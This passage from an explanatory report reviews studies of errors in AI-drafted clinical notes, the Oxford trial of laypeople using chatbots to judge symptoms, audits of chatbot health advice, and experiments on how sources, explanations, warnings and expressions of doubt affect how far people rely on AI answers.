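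### How often drafts invent things or leave them out

Most evaluations find that AI drafts leave out information more often than they invent it. The table compares three sets of drafts. The Stanford figures come from a 2025 pilot in which an AI system wrote summaries of patients' hospital stays (Stanford, 2026).

| Drafts | Number assessed | Something missing | Something invented |
|---|---|---|---|
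| Scribe notes, California, 2024 | 356 | 18% | 11.5% |
| Emergency discharge notes | 50 | 12% | 2% |
| Hospital summaries, Stanford, 2025 | 100 | 25% | 2% |

These figures do not show that one system is better than another, because the tasks and definitions differed. The Stanford physicians also chose which summaries to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they did not use, and the unused summaries may have been the worst.

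In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes under more controlled conditions. Medical residents and researchers read aloud 11 scripts based on real consultations, and the residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, of which 88 (69%) were omissions and ten were additions. A Canadian comparison of six scribes, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found omissions in all six.

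Inventions are more likely than omissions to be serious. The physicians in the California pilot rated 22% of inventions as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected them, compared with 11% of omissions. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, the same error as in the London record. In one serious omission, the draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

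O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which models invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Raters judged that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The invention rate is per sentence of the note, while the omission rate is per sentence of the conversation, which is usually much longer. Suppose a consultation has 100 sentences and the note has 25. At these rates, the average note would contain 0.37 invented sentences and omit 3.45 relevant ones. Counting only major errors, it would have 0.16 inventions and 0.58 omissions. More of the major errors would therefore be omissions, even though each invention is more dangerous.

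### Why omissions are harder to catch

Biro and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the difference between recognition and recall. A physician who reads that the patient should take aspirin for an ankle can recognize the error because the false sentence is on the screen. To notice that the note omits the weight loss, the physician has to remember it without a prompt, which gets harder if they see several more patients before reviewing the note.

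The measured omission rates may therefore be too low. In the California pilot, physicians assessed their drafts a median of about four hours after the visit, and they could report only the omitted details they remembered. Omissions also limit the usefulness of line-by-line reading and of automatic faithfulness tests like Vectara's, which check only what a summary contains.

In a test of a scribe that could see medicine packages as well as hear the conversation, however, incorrect entries outnumbered missing ones. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 36 incorrect entries and ten missing ones among 2,160 pieces of information about patients and their medicines. The video probably helped reduce omissions. The task may have helped too, because a medication history has an expected place for each drug's name, strength and directions, and a blank space is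 easier to notice than a missing sentence. But the scribe could still fill a space wrongly. In one case it recorded "nil known" for a patient who was allergic to prawns, so the next reader could conclude that the patient had no allergies.

Clinicians could use the same idea when they review ordinary notes. Before opening the draft, they could list the few points it must contain, then look for each one. That way, they recall the points before reading a fluent draft that may seem complete. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that hospitals require staff to check discharge summaries and referral letters against the source record specifically for omissions. O'Kane and colleagues expect that future AI scribes may prompt clinicians when essentials such as allergies are missing.

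### Compared with notes written by people

Notes by clinicians contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares summaries written by physicians and by GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The physicians had written theirs at the time of the stay. Reviewers checked both summaries for errors against all the notes from the stay, without knowing which was which.

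| Average errors per summary | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Reviewers rated the overall quality of the AI's and physicians' summaries about equally. They found the AI's summaries more concise but less complete, which fits their higher number of omissions. The potential for harm was low for both, at 0.84 out of 7 for the AI and 0.36 for physicians. Eleven errors could have caused permanent harm, six by the AI and five by physicians, and ten were omissions.

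The number of inventions did not differ reliably between the physicians' summaries and the AI's. Some of the physicians' inventions may have been true, since a physician may remember something about the patient that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who has only the notes would count such a detail as an invention, just as the annotators of news summaries counted the correct year of the London mayoral election.

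The study compared unedited AI drafts with finished physician summaries, but in practice a physician edits the draft. To match the physicians' average of 1.82 errors, the editor would have to remove about 37% of the AI's errors without adding any. For omissions alone, the editor would have to restore about half of what was missing. Editors would therefore have to correct a larger share of omissions than of errors overall, even though omissions are the hardest errors to notice.

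This problem may persist in newer models. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with physicians on records of 256 poisoning cases. Both models left out about twice as much as the physicians did and invented about the same amount. These results deserve limited weight because some of the paper's statistical tests do not fit its averages. For example, it reports no significant difference in average harm scores, although the averages and their spread imply a clear one.

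AI may do better when it works from a conversation. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, though more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. They also cite a finding that nurses failed to document half of the patient problems they had discussed. An AI scribe can draw on the whole conversation, while a busy clinician writes down what they remember and have time for. When the task is to summarize several days of notes, the physician may be better than the model at identifying which events mattered.

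Some omissions may also be harmless. In the emergency department study, physicians who wrote notes without AI left out the same items as the AI 58% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but the physicians included the items the other 42% of the time, and people can forget important things too.

The evidence on time is mixed. The Romanian users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, they did not report a reliably lower documentation burden than other staff. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with usual documentation. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies.

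In the Stanford pilot, physicians' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The pilot had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the AI. The median time per discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. If the saving is real, comparing the draft with several days of notes could easily use up those three minutes. A shorter check could cover only the items that would do the most harm if they were missing, such as allergies, medication changes and pending test results.

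## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms: the Oxford trial

A clinician can check an AI draft against the patient's chart. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain must decide whether to wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance, usually with only their symptoms and the chatbot's reply to go on.

In 2024 researchers at the University of Oxford tested how well people make this decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares people who used a chatbot with people who looked up the same symptoms however they normally would. Few of the experiments described so far had such a realistic comparison group.

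### Ten scenarios and two questions

The 1,298 participants were all adults living in the UK. Each judged up to two of ten written scenarios as if they were the patient. The conditions ranged from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

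Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any source, and most of its members used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers.

For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level. Participants also named the medical conditions behind their choice, and this answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on a list that four other doctors had drawn up. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

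| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with one of these models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People with their usual resources | ≈47% | no reliable difference from people with a model |

The 47% is an estimate based on the odds that Bean and colleagues report. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also better at naming "red flag" conditions, the serious ones that a patient should not miss.

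Most people in the trial chose the wrong level of care. In every group, they tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Where the right answers got lost

Given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one 69% of the time on average. Participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So out of 100 cases, there were about 26 in which the models could identify a relevant condition from the full scenario but didn't mention one in conversation, and at least 34 more in which they mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final answer.

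Some conditions never came up because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine did not. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. It is hard to blame the participant, since patients often don't know which details matter, and a doctor would have asked.

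The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two people with the brain haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and got a reply recommending emergency care. The other got a reply that listed migraine and tension headache as possible causes and recommended rest in a dark room. The missing detail explains part of the difference, but a stiff neck with sensitivity to light is a warning sign even without that detail.

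In two other conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two more, it focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

The largest loss of accuracy came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random choices from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

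The researcher Marvin Kopka told Live Science that people without medical training have "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's output is correct. The 15 participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) had the same difficulty. The replies looked complete but often included no source that participants could check.

### Why hallucination and trust explain only part of the failure

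The wrong emergency number fits the definition of a hallucination, but many of the other failures do not. GPT-4o said only that a migraine "might" be the cause of a bad headache and sensitivity to light, and a migraine can cause both. The reply was dangerous because it left out the haemorrhage, an omission as hard to notice as those in clinical notes. When a participant left out half the symptoms, a wrong suggestion could still be a reasonable response to the half they reported.

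Tests of medical knowledge do not detect these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

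Too much trust does not explain the results well either. Participants who copied out every condition the chatbot mentioned would have named a relevant one 69% of the time, about twice as often as participants actually did. That figure makes copying look better than it is, because the scoring did not penalize wrong conditions, and a patient with a list of three possible illnesses still has to decide what to do. But a participant who drops the right suggestion and keeps a wrong one is relying on the chatbot both too little and too much in the same answer.

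The transcripts and comments showed signs of both attitudes. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a piece of information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. On average, chatbot users were no more confident in their answers than the control group, unlike the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. The trial did not record how often people checked what a chatbot told them, so it cannot show whether they were complacent.

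More trust in the models would also have helped people less with choosing the level of care, because even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models were out of date when the trial appeared in February 2026. OpenAI told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that it had retired the model used in the study and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that the improvement will carry over to real users.

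There seems to be no repeat of the trial with models from 2026, but other researchers have retested parts of the process, starting with the information that users leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study of 13,917 people who discussed their own symptoms with an AI in the Fitbit app. Some participants led the conversation themselves, while others answered a series of questions from the AI before it suggested a diagnosis. The AI's list of five possible diagnoses was on average about 28% more accurate when it asked these questions first than when the user led the conversation. Both groups used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so better questions can recover much of the missing information even without a better model.

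The study had no group without AI, and it scored the AI's list, not what participants concluded from it. It therefore does not show whether people would take up the right suggestion, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most answers. A smaller Google study suggests that users' own impressions are a poor guide to this. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults prepare for a doctor's appointment with either a plain chatbot or one designed to gather their history and help them plan questions. Clinicians judged that the designed version fitted the patient's situation more often (98.9% versus 90.4%), but their ratings and participants' own were not significantly correlated.

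How well chatbots choose the right level of care is harder to assess. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

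In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the original instructions, the models had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. They chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. That is well above the 56.3% in the Oxford trial, but the cases were different, and many of them allowed either of two answers.

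For the four emergency vignettes, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter and in 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. In all the prose answers counted as errors, the models advised same-day care, which the graders classed with "within 24 to 48 hours". In many answers, they also told the patient to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. This could be good advice in a real conversation, but it relies on the patient to recognize the signs, and the Oxford participants were not good at picking out what mattered.

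The direction of the errors also varies between tests. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. With the standard prompt, the models recognized both emergencies every time but only 13.4% of the cases manageable at home. In the Oxford trial, people with chatbots did not reliably judge their cases to be more urgent than the control group did, although a cautious chatbot could in principle correct people's tendency to underestimate urgency.

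The age of the models is therefore a good objection to only some of the Oxford results. Newer chatbots ask more questions and probably give fewer inconsistent replies, but it is unknown whether people now choose better among a chatbot's suggestions. A trial listed on Syfrah could help answer this. Laypeople judge a case on their own, consult either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then revise their answers, so the trial can show how often people change a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, and how often they do the reverse.

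### Audits of chatbots' health answers

Other researchers have put health questions to chatbots and graded the replies. In the best-known recent example, an audit in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, reports that 49.6% of the 250 responses were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

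Cha writes in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but Hedrih's figures imply that it was one in five of all answers, or about 40% of the problematic ones. Cha also reports that the chatbots declined to answer only twice. Meta AI did so both times, when asked about the best anabolic steroids for building muscle and about alternatives to chemotherapy.

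These rates do not apply to ordinary health questions. Tiller and colleagues chose subjects on which misinformation is common. According to the Miami Herald, they designed many questions to "bait" the chatbots and graded the answers strictly. They collected the answers in February 2025, so the models are old. In an earlier audit at Penn State, nearly 76% of AI answers to health queries were accurate. The questions probably explain as much of the difference between the two audits as the models do.

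Another study that Cha describes fits the Oxford findings more closely. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical reference book and revealed the information in stages. When the models had little information, they settled on a diagnosis too early and were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well once the information was more complete. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this early stage by giving models a finished case, in which somebody has already decided which symptoms matter.

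Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods from the web. In 2024 researchers invented an eye disorder called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, according to Cha, chatbots were telling users about the condition as if it were real. As with the hot springs at Weldborough, a reader who checked the chatbot's answer against its source would have found the same claim there.

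None of these audits included readers, who might or might not have believed the bad answers.

### A health chatbot that gave false advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested what people do with false health advice. They had 477 participants talk to an AI assistant that gave misinformation, and varied how conversational the assistant was and whether participants could verify what it said.

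According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, the participants were American adults who believed they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but everyone saw the same prepared dialogue. The conversational version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The other version did none of this.

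People trusted the conversational version more. They were less likely to see it as cold and mechanical, which was associated with greater trust, but they did not consider it more accurate or objective. Yazan and colleagues also concluded from their experiment with multiple-choice questions that a warm style leads people to trust a chatbot when they are unsure.

Participants saw one of four versions of the check: no way to verify the information, a button that did not work, a button they had to use, or a button they could choose to use. Of the 122 people who could choose, 61 pressed it. People who verified the information found it much less credible, while the button that did not work made almost no difference.

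People who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, so their lower ratings alone don't prove that checking changed their minds. The group that had to check provides better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to it. But the experiment tested checking only with false information, so we can't tell whether checking helped people distinguish true advice from false or would have lowered their trust in any advice.

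Half of the people did not check, even though checking took only one click. But they had no symptoms and nothing to lose, so a patient deciding whether to take a medicine might check more often. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison.

### How many people ask chatbots about their health

About a quarter of American adults use chatbots for health information, according to a West Health and Gallup survey of some 5,600 people that Cha reported in April 2026. A poll by the health research organization KFF, cited in OrthoAtlanta's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice*, puts the share at about a third. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that one in six American adults did so at least once a month. The surveys used different questions, so they do not give a precise rate of growth, but the practice is clearly common.

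In the West Health and Gallup survey, 14% of users, or about 14 million people, said that because of what AI told them, they had not seen a health professional they would otherwise have seen. The figures do not quite match, since 14% of a quarter of American adults would be about nine million people. The 14% may refer to people who had used AI over a longer period.

The other 86% did not necessarily consult a clinician. Many would not have made an appointment anyway, and others may have made one because of the chatbot. About a third of users trusted the AI, a third did not, and the rest were unsure. Like the staff at the Romanian hospital, many people evidently use a tool they say they do not trust.

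Skipping an appointment because of AI is harmless and saves time and money if the problem is a cold, but could be fatal if it is a brain haemorrhage. The survey cannot separate these cases. It also does not compare AI with search engines, which may have kept people away from doctors too. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in online searches for symptoms predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same complaints.

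## Source links, explanations and warnings: what makes people check

A chatbot can show its sources, explain its answer, or warn that it may be wrong. Any of these may lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, either because they get better at telling wrong answers from right ones or because they reject more answers of both kinds. To know which has happened, we also need to know how often people accepted right answers.

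### Checking against an article, a passage or an explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how people check facts that an AI has extracted from documents, a task becoming common in research and law. They used three news articles about threatened animals and showed participants five answers for each, such as where the research took place, what technology it used and what it found.

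All of the AI's real answers were correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. For example, it replaced camera traps with drones carrying thermal cameras. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

The 162 participants, all from the United States, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third had the full article, and another third had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The rest had an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article. In the table, figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published averages.

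| Result | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | ≈74% | ≈81% | ≈41% |
| Right answers rejected | ≈9% | ≈16% | ≈2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, even though they behaved differently. People who saw an explanation accepted nearly every answer, which works fairly well when 70% of the answers are right. They missed more than half of the errors but were as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

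People given passages caught the most errors but also rejected the largest number of correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that they may have rejected answers the passages did not contain enough to confirm. This is more likely with a summary of a whole article than with a single fact such as a location. On the summaries and lists, people given the full article were reliably more accurate than people given an explanation. On the single facts, the three groups did about equally well.

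The best aid depends on how common errors are. If only 4% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the study, people with an explanation would accept 2.4 wrong answers and reject 1.9 right ones out of every 100. People with the full article would accept 1.1 wrong answers and reject 8.8 right ones. The article would then be the better aid only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for a database of drug trials, since rejecting a right answer usually leads only to a second look.

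The experiment's design probably made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. A model free to disagree would probably have misled people less often. The researchers also told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Believing what looks like an independent second opinion is not careless, especially with no article to compare it with.

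The study also does not show how many people would check without being asked to. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had hardly used the supporting material, and they replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their results are about *d* in the earlier formula for errors left after checking, the share of errors that a check finds, not *c*, the share of drafts that people check.

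### Why sources and explanations have different effects

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) let participants choose whether to check an AI's answers. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

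| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came with nothing added, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong when they guess.

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow its wrong answers less often without making them reject more of its right ones.

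The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, *q* × *L* × *d* > *C*, helps explain the difference. A link lowers *C*, the time and effort a check takes. An explanation leaves *C* unchanged but lowers the reader's estimate of *q*, the chance of an error. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar contrast, saying that sources make an answer easier to check while explanations make it feel complete.

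The participants' ratings fit this account. When an answer came with only an explanation, they rated its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

Sources can also make an answer feel complete. In the same experiment, sources raised people's confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. All the links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people trusted answers more when they included references, even fabricated ones, and lost trust only when they looked the references up. An invented reference could therefore do more harm than no reference.

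An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. But the contradictions all came from three questions, whose answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so we don't know whether contradictions would have led people to reject them too.

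People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw sources alone, and most likely to accept right ones when they saw sources with an explanation. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, sources with an explanation would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Chatbots are probably right more often than that on most everyday questions, so giving both is reasonable unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

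Other experiments have found the same drawback of explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest having the model argue both for and against a claim, which seems to reduce this problem without eliminating it.

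AI explanations can mislead beginners in medicine, and may not help them even when correct. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

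### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A general warning is easy to add. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three vignettes. They then read feedback arguing for the other diagnosis, presented as coming from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

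Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it. The estimate is imprecise, and the warning could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of a change. Students seldom followed ChatGPT even without the warning, so the warning could not have reduced this by much. The trial also cannot show whether the warning made students reject correct advice, because the researchers wrote each vignette to fit both diagnoses.

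In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a warning on advice that was clearly right or wrong. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from ChatGPT. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

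| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change after which people followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often. On a measure that combines the two, the improvement was statistically significant for the LSAT questions but not for the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the three designs, and this was the only significant one, so it may well be due to chance. They point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Their participants saw the reminder only four times, while someone who uses a chatbot at work might see it thousands of times.

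The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Without a warning, Bo's participants followed 56% of the wrong advice on the LSAT questions, so their reliance had much more room to fall than the medical students' did.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cover, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A company may also undermine its own warning by advertising the same chatbot as reliable.

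More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who told people what kinds of mistakes an AI tended to make. This helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. A hospital could similarly tell staff that its AI scribe often leaves out symptoms, for example, so they know what to look for.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

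A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer instead of showing the same warning every time. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers chose these answers at random, so the phrase did not indicate which answers were wrong.

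| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrase reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal version had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The averages also suggest that when the AI expressed doubt, participants accepted fewer of the wrong answers (about half, down from about two thirds) but still accepted nearly all of the right ones. These are rough estimates because the published averages come from a statistical model.

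Randomly placed doubt probably made people more accurate by prompting some of them to look for better information. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. A search can confirm a right answer as well as expose a wrong one. Bo's participants could not consult anything else, so when highlighting made them doubt the advice, they could only think harder or reject it.

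How a model words its confidence strongly affects whether people check its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would accept a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They accepted 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". They still accepted 68% of answers with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's". Looking up a right answer takes time, but the person can still end up accepting it.

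A chatbot that expressed doubt at random would soon waste users' time. To stay useful, the phrase has to appear mainly on wrong answers, and Yona and colleagues' results suggest that models can identify these only imperfectly. Companies may also be reluctant to use it, because people who saw the first-person phrase were less willing to use the system again (an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who never saw it).

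### Highlighting doubtful words and making people answer first

Highlighting can show readers which part of an answer to doubt. Bo and colleagues shaded the words the model had given a low probability. On the LSAT questions, this made people resist wrong advice more often. The share of right advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%, but that fall could be due to chance. On the jar task, though, highlighting reliably reduced the share of helpful advice that people adopted in full, from 47% to 30%. It also made people rate ChatGPT as less accurate and less helpful.

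A word can have a low probability just because there are many ways to say the same thing, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Participants in Bo's experiment did not know how the program had chosen the words, so they may have mistaken harmless differences in wording for doubt about the argument.

Highlighting may work better when the doubtful item is a single number. Bo and colleagues report that it reduced overreliance in Spatharioti and colleagues' research on choosing a car. A buyer who sees a highlighted cargo figure knows exactly what to look up, unlike someone who sees a shaded word in a logical argument. The coloured lights for physicians described earlier are similar but apply to whole recommendations.

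Other designs make people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait for it. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, tested designs of this kind on decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions.

The likely drawback of answering first is that people also stick to their own wrong answers when the AI is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI was usually right, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's answer first. Everyone in Bo's experiment answered first, but even with unchanged advice, they rejected about a third of the right advice on the LSAT questions and followed more than half of the wrong advice, so answering first evidently does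 not give people the knowledge to judge the advice.

Leaving out the final answer had a clearer downside. In one version, Bo and colleagues gave participants the steps for estimating the beans but left the last calculation to them. The share who moved their estimate at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Many people apparently decided that the calculation was not worth doing. Designs that add work without making the answer easier to check are likely to reduce reliance on both good and bad advice.

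### Do people open the sources?

Sources can make checking easier only for people who use them. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when Google was showing AI-generated summaries above many search results. The data covered nearly 69,000 searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* also reports.

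The summaries may not have caused the drop from 15% to 8%. Google decides which searches get a summary, and these may be simple questions that need no further reading. The figures also cover only one month in 2025, and both the summaries and people's habits may have changed since.

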